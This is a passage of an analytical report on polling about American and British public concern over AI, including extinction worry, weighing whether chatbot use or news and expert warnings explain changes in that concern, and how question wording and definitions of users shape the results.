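Usefulness is the best-supported explanation. In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found that 30% of adults thought chatbots helped their productivity and 5% thought chatbots hurt it. Because 49% of adults used chatbots, this means about 61% of users thought chatbots helped and 10% thought they hurt. Efficiency was also the most common reason people gave Kennedy and colleagues for rating AI's benefits to society as high. Usefulness would explain why Annenberg's heavy users stood out on education and medicine but not on privacy.

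A useful tool gives people reason for hope without necessarily removing their fears. Ipsos notes that the same people are often both excited and nervous about AI. In Pew's 2025 survey, 42% of those who interacted with AI most often were more concerned than excited, and another 41% were equally concerned and excited. Together, 83% were at least as concerned as excited, compared with 96% of those who interacted with it least. This gap is 13 points, while the gap in the share who were more concerned than excited is 20 points, so part of the difference between the groups comes from greater excitement rather than less concern.

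Chatbots could plausibly also give people a sense of control, since users decide when to open and close them. At first sight, the results by age in the same survey support this. Among adults under 30, who interacted with AI more often, 42% felt they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives, compared with 74% of those 65 and over. Younger adults were also less worried, with 47% more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 56% of the older group.

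People with postgraduate degrees were more than twice as likely as people with no education beyond high school to interact with AI several times a day (46% against 20%), and they were less concerned (43% against 54%). But they were more likely to feel they had little or no control (62% against 54%), so a feeling of control probably doesn't explain their lower concern.

The remaining explanation for users' calm is that they see AI make mistakes and so find it harder to picture as a threat. This probably isn't the main reason, because users seem to have a higher opinion of AI's abilities than non-users do. In NORC's November poll, 80% of daily users had some or a lot of trust in information from AI, compared with 20% of never-users. In YouGov's March 2025 poll, weekly users were more likely than others to expect AI to become smarter than people.

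But most daily users trusted AI's information only partly. Only 5% of all adults trusted it "a lot". Even if all of them used AI daily, they would have been less than a quarter of daily users, so at least 56% of daily users had only "some" trust. Many may have learned when to check an answer, and knowing where a tool fails can make it less alarming, even to someone impressed by it.

Reassurance of this kind should wear off as models make fewer mistakes, but there is no sign of that yet. The share of daily users who expected AI to make society worse went from 34% in August 2025 to 31% in November, and the share of Annenberg's heavy users who expected a negative impact went from 34% to 29% between its two waves. Both changes are within the margin of error, and a few months is a short time to see such an effect.

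## The view that worry rose for reasons other than personal use

Fewer than a fifth of American adults had used ChatGPT by the summer of 2023, but nearly nine in ten had heard about AI. TechNewsWorld's *Pew Finds More Americans Worried About AI Than Excited by It* (2023) reports that by August 33% had heard a lot about it and 56% had heard a little. To cause the 14-point rise in general concern since December 2022, news and conversation would have had to make about 16 in every 100 of those people newly concerned (14 divided by 0.89). Personal use of ChatGPT would have had to do the same to 78 in every 100 users, which is implausible.

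This difference in reach is the simplest argument for the third view. It doesn't show which news mattered, or whether there would have been as much of it if nobody had used chatbots.

### The warnings of 2023

Two public warnings stand out. On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter calling on AI developers to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed the statement, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

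| Date | Event | Poll result |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | | 7% of Britons name AI as a likely cause of human extinction |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | |
| December 2022 | | 38% of US adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life |
| 22 March 2023 | Pause letter | |
| 3 April 2023 | | 46% of US adults have extinction concern |
| 30 May 2023 | Center for AI Safety statement | |
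| Around June 2023 | | 17% of Britons name AI as a likely cause of human extinction |
| August 2023 | | 52% of US adults more concerned than excited |
| November 2023 | | 43% of US adults have extinction concern |

The effects of ChatGPT and the pause letter would have been easiest to tell apart in the months between them, but the only result from that period is the December 2022 figure for general concern. It came within about a month of ChatGPT's release, too early to show much effect of using it, and the next result in that series came after both warnings. The American question about extinction was first asked twelve days after the letter, and the British series has one result from before ChatGPT and the next from after the letter. The dates alone therefore cannot show how much of the rise, if any, the warnings caused.

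The April polls are a small test of whether reading a warning affects concern. In the poll of 3 April, YouGov asked the extinction question third, after a question about a six-month pause that mentioned the letter and its reference to "profound risks to society and humanity". A few days later, YouGov questioned a new sample without that lead-in. Extinction concern was 46% in both polls. Reading a sentence about the letter made no measurable difference, though the comparison could have missed an effect of about 3 points, and the letter had already been in the news for two weeks when both polls were taken.

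The Center for AI Safety statement did not produce a lasting rise in extinction concern in the US, which was 3 points lower in November than in April. Kestin and Soares cite a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 70% agreed with the statement. That is 15 points more than among US adults in June, but the two polls sampled different populations, so the difference isn't evidence that agreement jumped within a month. Thinking that governments should make a risk a priority is also different from being worried about it.

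### The British series

Unlike the US, Britain has a survey question about AI and extinction that dates from before ChatGPT. YouGov (2023) asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. The share choosing robots or AI was 5% in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% about fifteen months later. No other cause gained over those fifteen months. If Britons took up ChatGPT about as fast as Americans did, roughly 14% to 18% of them had used it by then. Use alone could then explain the 10-point rise only if it led 56% to 71% of users to add AI to their list. That is hard to believe, since only 55% of all respondents chose nuclear war, the most popular answer.

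YouGov attributes the rise in worry to both ChatGPT and the warnings. Results from before 2023 suggest that warnings alone were not enough to cause it. Stephen Hawking told the BBC in 2014 that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, but two years later only one in twenty Britons put AI on the list. Perhaps people took such warnings seriously only once they could see a machine that wrote fluent English, or perhaps the 2023 warnings had more signatories and more coverage.

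Respondents were comparing threats, so their answers to the question don't show how worried they were. Britons became more likely to name AI as a possible cause of human extinction, but they were no more likely than a year earlier to expect an extinction event in their lifetime (9% to 11% did).

On another question in the series, the share of Britons who wanted the government to have contingency plans for threats from robots and AI rose from 27% in 2016 to 44% in 2022, then to 64% in 2023. Nearly half of the total rise came before ChatGPT was released.

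### General concern by age

If personal use raised concern, concern should have risen most in the age groups that used chatbots most. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) provides data to check this. The table shows the percentage of each age group who were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life.

| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
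|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |
| Change, 2022 to 2023 | +14 | +13 | +14 | +16 | +16 |
| Change, 2023 to 2026 | 0 | +13 | +3 | −12 | −2 |

From 2022 to 2023, concern rose by almost the same amount in every age group, although older people used ChatGPT least. Personal use cannot explain the 16-point rise among people 65 and over. In 2022, 55% of them were not yet more concerned than excited. Even if everyone in that 55% who tried ChatGPT had become more concerned than excited, 29% of the age group would have had to try it to produce the rise (16 divided by 0.55). Three years later, by Olson's figures, only 23% of people that age had ever used a chatbot.

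Something that reached all ages about equally would explain the rise in concern much better, and news coverage is the obvious candidate. Chatbot use could still have had an effect. Suppose news raised concern by 16 points at every age, the share who had tried ChatGPT was 30 percentage points higher among the young than among the old, and trying it lowered concern by 10 points. Concern would then have risen 3 points less among the young, as it did. But a 3-point difference could also be due to chance.

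By contrast, concern among all adults was the same in 2026 as in 2023, but only because changes at different ages cancelled out. The under-30s, who used chatbots most, became much more concerned, while people aged 50 to 64 became much less concerned.

No single effect of use, the same at every age, can explain this pattern alone. If use raised concern, as it first appears to, people 65 and over should have had the largest fall because they used chatbots least, but theirs was only 2 points. The theory that use reassures people fits the 50-to-64 group but fits the under-30s badly.

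Some of the change comes from people moving between age groups. A fifth of those aged 50 to 64 in 2026 were 47 to 49 in 2023, so they came from a less concerned group. If nobody had changed their mind, this would have lowered the older group's figure by about 2 points, which leaves 10 points to explain. A quarter of the under-30s were too young for the 2023 survey. If the others had kept their views, about 94% of these newcomers would need to be concerned to account for the whole rise.

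Expected job losses are a more promising explanation for young adults. Between 2024 and 2026, Pew Research Center found that the share expecting AI to reduce US jobs over 20 years grew by 12 points among under-30s, 8 points at ages 30 to 49, 5 points at 65 and over, and 3 points at 50 to 64. General concern changed in the same order over those two years, by +16, +4, 0 and −9 points. Four groups would fall in the same order by chance one time in 24, so the match is only suggestive. Gallup found a faster change, with the share of adults under 30 expecting job losses within ten years rising from 62% to 75% in one year.

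Fear for jobs can't fully explain the rise in worry, because people aged 50 to 64 became more likely to expect job losses but less concerned about AI overall. Using chatbots may also contribute to that fear. For example, a student who watches a chatbot finish an assignment in ten seconds may expect less demand for people who do that kind of work.

A second survey casts doubt on the idea that chatbot use explains young people's concern. Research!America (2026), a group that campaigns for medical research, asked people to choose between a statement about AI's benefits and one about its risks, such as loss of privacy. Sixty percent of those aged 18 to 24 chose the statement about risks, compared with 37% of those aged 25 to 34. Chatbot use is unlikely to differ enough between neighbouring age groups to explain the 23-point gap, though surveys often include few people that young.

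All of these age comparisons are about general concern. In April 2023, the age pattern was reversed for concern about extinction, so the pattern in Pew's series may not hold for worry about catastrophe.

### Extinction concern as use grew

YouGov has asked Americans about extinction from AI often enough to compare the trend with the growth in chatbot use. YouGov published the two results from 2023, and MarketingProfs, a marketing publication, reported the one from December 2024.

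| Poll | People | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned | Use AI tools at least weekly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 19% | 46% | – |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 18% | 43% | – |
| 14–18 March 2024 | 1,073 | 15% | 39% | – |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | – | 36% | – |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 | 14% | 37% | 28% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 16% | 43% | 32% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 18% | 45% | 37% |

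Extinction concern fell by 10 points in twenty months, then rose by 9 in the next sixteen. The margins of error on these changes are about 4 and 6 points, so both are probably real. YouGov had already found a decline by March 2024 and found little recovery a year later, so the low point was not an isolated result.

The share of adult citizens using AI tools at least weekly rose from 20% in June 2023 to 28% in March 2025, and by another 9 points by spring 2026. Concern about extinction fell 9 points over roughly the first period and rose 8 points over the second. New weekly users could not have caused the whole fall, because even if all of them had stopped worrying, concern would have dropped by only 8 points. To cause the whole rise, 89 in every 100 new weekly users in the second period would have had to start worrying.

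This is good evidence that the spread of chatbots to new users did not drive the national trend. It is much weaker evidence about whether using chatbots changes how worried a person is, since even a 10-point effect among new weekly users would have moved the national figure by less than 1 point.

It also does not rule out an effect that changed as the models improved. If better models alarmed existing users too, the 8-point rise would be spread across all 37% of adults who used AI weekly in 2026. For that to happen, 22 in every 100 of them would have to have become concerned, which is a large share but not an impossible one.

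Supporters of the third view face a similar problem. They can explain the decline in 2024 as fading memories of the previous spring's warnings, and the recovery in 2025 as a response to newer headlines. But they could match any rise to some alarming headline about AI. A fair test would count the warnings in the news each month and check whether concern followed the count, but these polls don't include such a count.

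### The warnings of September 2026

Polls taken around a new round of warnings in September 2026 come closer to testing this view. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports on a poll taken from 18 to 21 September, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes a similar rise in concern in Britain after a week of warnings. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

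The 73% is not comparable with YouGov's 45% from the spring. It refers to a system that "could potentially threaten" survival, which is a milder prospect than the end of the human race that YouGov asked about. YouGov also let people answer "not sure", and 18% did.

Quinnipiac University did repeat one question from March, on whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. The share expecting more harm was 53%. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported 55% in March, up 11 points from a year earlier. The large rise in this concern came before the September warnings, and the warnings did not add to it. Warnings about rogue AI may make people more worried about catastrophe without changing what they expect in their own lives, but showing that would require an earlier result for the survival question.

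The difference between liberals and conservatives is harder to explain by personal use. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that extinction concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026 among liberals, but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. If personal use caused this, either chatbots spread among liberals and hardly at all among conservatives, or using them worried liberals but not conservatives. It seems more likely that liberals and conservatives heard different things about AI from the politicians and media they trust.

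Answers to questions about extinction may also change easily because many people don't have firm views on it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. Only 6% of voters listed AI among their two most important issues.

### Hearing about AI and using it

When general concern jumped in 2023, some commentators blamed the press. Daniel Castro, director of the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, told TechNewsWorld that Americans were concerned "because they mostly see negative headlines about the technology". Neither he nor the other commentators offered data on headlines.

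In Pew's August 2023 survey, the share of adults who had heard a lot about AI had grown by 7 points, to 33%. Even if all of these additional people had gone from unconcerned to concerned, they would account for only half of the 14-point rise. Hearing more about AI can't explain the rest, at least on this coarse scale. People may have been hearing worse things about it, which would fit Castro's explanation.

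Castro also suggested that the meaning of "AI" had changed, because people who answered the question in 2021 "were thinking about very different technologies". Someone who had always been comfortable with film recommendations but uneasy about machines that write could have expressed little worry in 2021 and more in 2023 without changing their mind about either technology. They could have done so just from knowing that ChatGPT existed, without having used it or heard a warning.

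Comparing people who have heard a lot about AI with people who have heard a little doesn't isolate the effect of news, because news stories lead people to try chatbots, and people who use chatbots notice more of the stories. It would be better to compare users and non-users who have heard the same amount about AI. Even that comparison would be imperfect, since people who say they have heard "a lot" may be counting what they learned by using a chatbot.

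### How an argument moved one audience

Kestin and Soares measured how listening to a warning about AI for an hour affected people's views. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Before and after the event, people answered the same anonymous survey, in which they estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies developed it largely unimpeded.

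About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among them, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 left it unchanged. The effect depended on how much participants had already heard about the subject.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
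| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Nobody had to use a chatbot for this to happen, so the result supports the claim that arguments alone can raise worry. If the pattern holds for the public, warnings should have raised worry most in early 2023, when the idea was new to most people. The pattern fits less well with the rise in extinction concern after 2024, when more people had already heard the argument.

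But this audience was unusual. They had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title, and 93% of them agreed with the Center for AI Safety statement when they arrived, compared with about 40% of the Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024. People who come to hear an argument may be easier to persuade than people who come across it in a headline, or harder if they have already made up their minds.

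The design has other weaknesses. There was no comparison group. The speaker was one of the two researchers, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous survey. The survey asked about prior familiarity only after the event, when people who had just changed their minds may have been more inclined to say they had known little. That would exaggerate the difference between newcomers and experts.

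### The effect of other people's use

Supporters of the first view can reply that all this evidence concerns a person's own use, and that chatbots can also worry people who never use them. A teacher who has never opened ChatGPT may become alarmed when her students hand in essays written with it. A journalist may describe an unsettling conversation with a chatbot to a million readers. On this account, much of the worry that the third view attributes to news comes indirectly from other people's use of chatbots.

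Talking to users can affect far more people than using ChatGPT does. Suppose 18% of adults have used ChatGPT and everyone regularly talks to five others. If users are scattered at random, the chance that none of the five is a user is 0.82⁵, or 37%, so 63% of people know at least one. To raise national concern by 14 points, knowing a user would have to make about 22% of those people newly concerned, while using ChatGPT would have to make 78% of users newly concerned. Users actually cluster among the young and educated, so fewer than 63% of people would know one, but still many more than 18%. Conversations with users would also explain why concern rose about equally at all ages in 2023, since grandparents hear about ChatGPT from their grandchildren.

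The reply is less convincing when applied to the expert warnings. The pause letter was a response to GPT-4, and researchers could have been alarmed by that model even if OpenAI had never released it to the public. But public use may have made the warnings newsworthy. Editors had more reason to put a letter about GPT-4 on the front page once millions of readers had tried its predecessor.

A pollster could test part of this by asking non-users whether their friends, relatives or colleagues use chatbots. If other people's use spreads worry, non-users who know many users should be more worried than non-users of the same age and education who know none. If they aren't, news and warnings become a more likely explanation.

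## Whether the polls measured the same worry and the same use

The first two views look like opposites, but YouGov found evidence for both within six weeks. In April 2023, frequent users of AI tools were more concerned about extinction than people who never used them. In a poll from 20 to 23 May, YouGov (2023) asked whether programs that generate text, such as ChatGPT, would be good or bad for society. Only 11% of frequent users said bad, compared with 34% of all adult citizens. About a quarter of the public were frequent users, so the share among everyone else was about 42%:

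(0.34 − 0.25 × 0.11) / 0.75 ≈ 0.42

By the same method, about 41% of everyone else were concerned about extinction in April, compared with 63% of frequent users. Frequent users were 22 points more likely than others to be worried on that question and 31 points less likely on the other. YouGov defined frequent users the same way both times and drew both samples from its volunteers. The lower worry that pollsters found among users in 2025 and 2026 may be due more to the questions they asked than to any change in users since 2023.

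### Four different questions

The best-known results come from four questions. One is the question behind Pew's series on general concern. Pew Research Center (2023) asked it of 11,201 adults in the summer of 2023.

| Pollster | What people had to judge | Period | Neutral answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | How concerned they are that AI will end the human race | No limit | Not sure |
| Gallup | Whether AI is just the latest advance, or is very different and threatens harm | No limit | None |
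| Pew Research Center | Whether more AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited | The present | Equally concerned and excited |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Whether AI's impact on the US will be positive or negative | Next ten years | Equally positive and negative, or not sure |

Only YouGov mentioned extinction. Someone who expects AI to destroy humanity in 2060 could truthfully tell Annenberg that AI's impact over the next ten years will be positive.

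Each of Gallup's statements combined two claims. People who chose the worried statement agreed both that AI is "very different" from earlier technology and that it threatens harm. No statement suited people who think AI is very different but will do enormous good, or people who see it as one more harmful invention.

The neutral answers seem to explain why Gallup found a wider gap than Annenberg. In Annenberg's June–July 2026 wave, 37% of heavy users and 22% of non-users expected AI's good and bad effects to balance out. Adding those who expected a positive impact brings the totals to 66% and 31%, close to Gallup's 71% and 35%, and makes the gaps almost identical (35 and 36 points). The two polls may have measured much the same attitude, except that Gallup made ambivalent people choose a side. If so, "comfortable" overstates how positive many users were, since only 29% of Annenberg's heavy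 users expected a positive impact.

AI Impacts, a research group that catalogues surveys about AI, lists Pew's 2021 results, which show a similar pattern. The middle answer was the most common, with 45% of respondents equally excited and concerned, 37% more concerned and 18% more excited.

### Expecting benefits and fearing extinction

Suppose someone thinks there is a 95% chance that AI will cure diseases and make most people richer, and a 5% chance that it will kill everyone. She could tell Annenberg that she expects a positive impact, because that is the likely outcome, and also tell YouGov that she is very concerned about extinction, because she can't rule it out.

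Many frequent users in 2023 must have held some such combination of views. In May, 52% of them said AI text generation would be good for society. If 63% were still concerned about extinction, at least 15% held both views, because the two shares add up to 115%. Only 11% said text generation would be bad, so at least 52% were concerned about extinction but didn't call text generation bad. These minimums combine answers from two different samples and have margins of error of 8 to 10 points. Some of the overlap may also come from respondents who say yes to everything.

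Believing that AI is powerful could produce both attitudes, because a more powerful AI could do more good and more harm. If using chatbots leads people to believe this, it could raise both their hopes and their fear of extinction, and the first two views would both be right.

Gallup's result is harder to reconcile with the first view than Annenberg's is. Only about 29% of daily users chose the statement that AI is very different from earlier technology and threatens to harm humans and society. If 63% of daily users were concerned that AI will end the human race, at least 34% would have to hold that concern without choosing the statement. Some might do so because they don't think AI is very different from earlier technology. The gap would also be less strange if "concerned" meant only fairly mild worry.

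### What "concerned" leaves open

Rethink Priorities (2023), a think tank, pointed out that people might answer YouGov's question according to how probable extinction seems, how bad it would be, or how anxious the thought makes them. In April 2023, it surveyed 2,444 US adults from an opt-in pool, asking separately about likelihood and about worry in daily life, and adjusted the results to match the population.

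| Answer, April 2023 | Pollster | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end humanity | YouGov | 46% |
| AI very or somewhat likely to end humanity, with no time limit | YouGov | 44% |
| Worry a fair amount or more in daily life about AI's negative effects | Rethink Priorities | 28% |
| Extinction from AI moderately likely or more within 50 years | Rethink Priorities | 22% |
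| Extinction from AI moderately likely or more within 10 years | Rethink Priorities | 9% |
| AI the single most likely cause of extinction | Rethink Priorities | 4% |

Most of the 46% can't have been answering purely according to how bad extinction would be. An alien invasion that ended humanity would be just as final, but only 25% of YouGov's respondents were concerned about one. People who answered purely on that basis should have been concerned about all nine causes on YouGov's list, and one in ten respondents were. That tenth may leave out a few of them, because YouGov did not ask people how concerned they were about a cause they had called impossible. They therefore probably account for about 10 of the 46 points, or a little more.

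Likelihood seems to matter more, since nearly as many people called extinction by AI likely as were concerned about it. The two answers differed more for an act of God, which 62% called a likely cause of humanity's end but only 42% were concerned about, perhaps because some believers expect such an end without dreading it.

The time limit probably explains part of the drop from 44% to 22% and 9%. When YouGov asked about extinction from any cause, 51% thought it at least somewhat likely within a thousand years and 18% within ten. The answer scales also differed. Someone who sees a small but real chance might choose "somewhat likely" on YouGov's scale but "slightly likely" on Rethink Priorities' scale, and the 22% excludes "slightly likely" answers.

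Rethink Priorities found that 72% of adults worried little or not at all in their daily lives about AI's negative effects. Its question covered every kind of harm, so the share who worried at least a fair amount about extinction alone should be no higher than the remaining 28%. At least 18 of the 46 percentage points in YouGov's poll would then be people who were concerned about extinction when asked but seldom worried about AI otherwise. Rethink Priorities acknowledged that it had no comparable figures for other issues, and people may worry just as little from day to day about nuclear war.

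Rethink Priorities also found that daily worry about AI was more closely associated with expecting it to do net harm than with expecting extinction. General unease about AI is therefore a poor guide to whether someone thinks it could end humanity.

More recent answers also suggest that "concerned" is a mild word. When YouGov's spring 2026 poll let people choose any number of feelings about advances in AI, 47% chose "concerned" and 23% chose "scared". In the same poll, at least 65% were very or somewhat concerned about each of 15 other possible effects of AI, such as deepfakes and weaker mental health.

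Naming a threat can raise concern. In April 2023, before mentioning any causes, YouGov asked people how concerned they were about the end of the human race, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. When asked about specific causes, 46% were concerned about extinction by AI and 66% about extinction by nuclear weapons, although either would end the human race. YouGov compared this to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more likely than a broader one that includes it.

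People are less likely to name AI as a threat when they aren't given a list to choose from. Rethink Priorities (2024) asked people in the UK to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next 100 years, without offering any options. About 9% named AI, whereas 17% of Britons picked it from YouGov's list in 2023. The surveys differed in other ways, but a list probably reminds some people of a threat they would not otherwise have mentioned.

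### How YouGov redesigned its poll

After publishing its first result on extinction, YouGov responded to criticism on social media and in the press by changing the design within days.

- It dropped a question about whether AI would become more intelligent than people, and moved the question about a pause in AI development to after the extinction questions.
- It began by asking how likely humanity was to end within 10, 100, 1,000 or a million years, and how concerned people were about that regardless of the cause.
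- It asked how likely AI was to end humanity, and asked about concern only if people had not answered "impossible".
- It asked about eight other causes, including world war, pandemics and asteroids.
- It interviewed adult citizens instead of all adults.

Extinction concern was still 46%, although the 10% who called extinction by AI impossible now counted as unconcerned. The design changes may still have mattered, because YouGov made them all at once and their effects could have cancelled out. For example, the screening question may have lowered the figure while several questions about the end of humanity raised it.

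YouGov randomly assigned people to one of three wordings of its question about a pause. Support was 57% when the question included no arguments, 61% when it cited the open letter's warning, and 60% when it cited both the letter and its critics. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

Wording can matter far more when people weigh AI's benefits against its harms. Rethink Priorities found that 48% of adults expected more good than harm from AI, while only 9% did in a Monmouth University poll a few months earlier. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have brought hostile robots to mind. Monmouth also offered fewer answer options, and 46% chose the neutral one, compared with 19% in Rethink Priorities' survey. Because polls of the whole public can differ this much, comparing users in one poll with non-users in another would provide little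 evidence about the effect of use.

### People who weren't sure

Non-users are more likely than users to have no opinion about AI, which affects every gap between the two groups. Pollsters normally calculate percentages from everyone interviewed, so each "not sure" lowers the share giving a worried answer. The table shows the Annenberg Public Policy Center's figures recalculated without people who were unsure or gave no answer.

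| Wave (2026) | Group | Negative impact | Not sure | Negative, among people with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–March | Non-users | 46% | 23% | 60% |
| February–March | Light users | 47% | 8% | 51% |
| February–March | Heavy users | 34% | 5% | 36% |
| June–July | Non-users | 54% | 15% | 64% |
| June–July | Light users | 40% | 7% | 43% |
| June–July | Heavy users | 29% | 5% | 31% |

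Among non-users with an opinion, the share who were worried in the first wave is 46 / (100 − 23), or 60%. Counting only people with an opinion doubles the gap between heavy users and non-users in that wave, from −12 to −24 points, and widens it from −25 to −33 in the second. Some of the apparent widening between the waves therefore came from non-users making up their minds. Light users were also 9 points less worried than non-users in the spring on this measure, though they had seemed no calmer when everyone was counted.

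On YouGov's extinction question, the same uncertainty would have the opposite effect on the gap. If half of the people with an opinion were concerned, among users and non-users alike, but 5% of users and 23% of non-users were unsure, YouGov would report that about 48% of users and 39% of non-users were concerned. Users would look 9 points more worried, although the two groups would differ only in how many people had an opinion.

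Uncertainty among non-users always makes users look more worried by comparison. It would have exaggerated the gap in YouGov's April 2023 poll, where users were more worried, and it hid part of the gap in Annenberg's, where users were less worried. Correcting for it strengthens the case for the second view in both polls.

Differences in how many people were unsure probably can't account for all of YouGov's 26-point gap. Even if 25% of never-users and 5% of frequent users had been unsure, the gap would still have been 17 points, and YouGov's 3 April poll found only 13% of all adults unsure.

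Leaving out unsure people isn't always right. Someone with no opinion about AI is not worried about it, so they belong in the total when calculating the share of people who worry. Using a chatbot might also turn "not sure" into a definite answer. That would be a real effect of use, and it could raise the shares of both worried and unworried people.

### Who counted as a user

In early 2026, the share of Americans who counted as non-users ranged from about a sixth to half, depending on the question. The table uses two polls that YouGov conducted within days of each other, and YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) reports the second.

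| Pollster | What counted as use | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | Using or interacting with AI in the past month | 16% |
| YouGov, 31 March–2 April | Using "AI tools", however rarely | 26% |
| YouGov, 1–5 April | Using "AI tools", however rarely | 31% |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February | Ever using a chatbot | about 51% |

The difference between YouGov's two figures is small enough to be due to chance. Most of the remaining variation comes from the noun each question used. "Interacting with AI" can include almost any software, while "chatbot" excludes translation apps and photo editors. Even people who said they used AI tools may seldom have had a conversation with one. In YouGov's poll of 1–5 April, 60% of adults had used AI to look up an answer, but only 24% had used it to draft or proofread text, and 14% had talked to it for companionship.

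Gallup's 2025 results show how much higher reported use could be if people interpret "AI" broadly. Fewer than a third of adults used generative AI at least weekly, but 45% used voice assistants that often and 65% used personalised content such as film recommendations.

Some pollsters reduce the ambiguity by naming products. Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #2304010* (2023), from the first week of April, asked how often people had used AI applications in the past month and gave ChatGPT and Google's Bard as examples. Quinnipiac University (2025) named ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, and found that 41% of Americans used such tools "very often" or "sometimes", though respondents could have taken "sometimes" to mean anything from twice a week to twice a year.

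Vague answer options can also cause non-users to be counted as users. The share answering "never" rose from 32% in the January 2023 *Daily Survey* to 42% in YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023), a June poll that offered exact frequencies such as "less frequently than monthly". Some of those who had said "not very often" probably could not recall a single occasion once the options became precise, since it's unlikely that millions of people gave up AI in the spring after ChatGPT's release.

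The results also depend on how often people must use AI to count as users. In YouGov's poll of 31 March to 2 April 2026, 18% of adults used AI tools daily, 37% at least weekly and 65% at all. Gallup compared daily users with people who never used AI, which leaves out everyone in between and tends to widen the gap. If daily users were 10% to 20% of adults, comparing them with everyone else would have given Gallup a gap of 24 to 28 points instead of 36.

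### How the never-users changed

In early 2023, more than four in five adults had not tried ChatGPT. It is less clear that most adults didn't use "AI tools", because the 42% who answered "never" in June were a majority only when combined with the 17% who weren't sure how often they used them. In YouGov's poll of 31 March to 2 April 2026, the corresponding figures were 26% and 8%.

Between the two polls, the share of never-users fell most among older people. It dropped by 24 points among both those aged 45 to 64 and those 65 and over, compared with 4 points at ages 30 to 44 and 10 points among the under-30s, whose share was much lower to begin with. The remaining never-users were therefore slightly younger, as a group, than before.

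Non-users' reasons for not using AI had probably changed more than their ages. In January 2023, 54% of adult citizens had heard nothing about ChatGPT, so many people weren't using it because they didn't know it existed. Later, non-use was more often a decision. In Annenberg's summer 2026 wave, only 19% of non-users had heard nothing about AI. In YouGov's *AI Usage* poll, 20% of adults had not used AI to look up an answer and would not consider it, compared with 14% who had not but would consider it.

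This change could make non-users look more worried without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that in 2023, 12% of adults refuse to use AI, and 70% of them expect it to do harm. Another 30% of adults haven't tried it yet, and 35% of them expect harm. Together they are the 42% who never use AI, and 45% of them expect harm. If people from the second group, equal to 16% of all adults, then start using AI, the never-users shrink to 26% of adults, and the share of them expecting harm rises to 51%.

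Such sorting may have widened the gaps that pollsters found in 2025 and 2026. It can't have created the difference, because frequent users were already much more positive than other people in May 2023, when most non-users had barely had time to refuse chatbots.

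## How users and non-users differ in age, education, sex and party

In early 2023, people who often used AI tools were younger and better educated than people who never did, and more of them were men and Democrats. Each of these differences could make users look more or less worried about extinction, even if chatbots changed no one's mind. YouGov's April 2023 poll found a 26-point gap, but YouGov published no figure adjusted for these traits. Other polls from those months show how use varied with each trait, and several also show how worry varied, which gives a rough idea of how much of the gap each trait could explain.

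### How a trait shifts the user gap

A trait linked to both more chatbot use and more worry makes users look more worried than they otherwise would. A trait linked to less of both has the same effect, because it is more common among non-users and makes them look calmer. A trait linked to more of one and less of the other makes users look calmer.

For a trait that people either have or lack, the contribution to the user gap is the product of two differences:

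(share of users with the trait − share of non-users with it) × (share worried among people with the trait − share worried among people without it)

The formula assumes that users and non-users who are alike on the trait worry equally. Suppose that 60% of users and 40% of non-users are men, and that men are 10 points less likely than women to worry. Sex then contributes −2 points (0.20 × −10) to the gap between users and non-users. Adjusting for sex would widen the gap to 7 points if a poll found users 5 points more worried than non-users, but narrow it to 3 points if the poll found them 5 points less worried.

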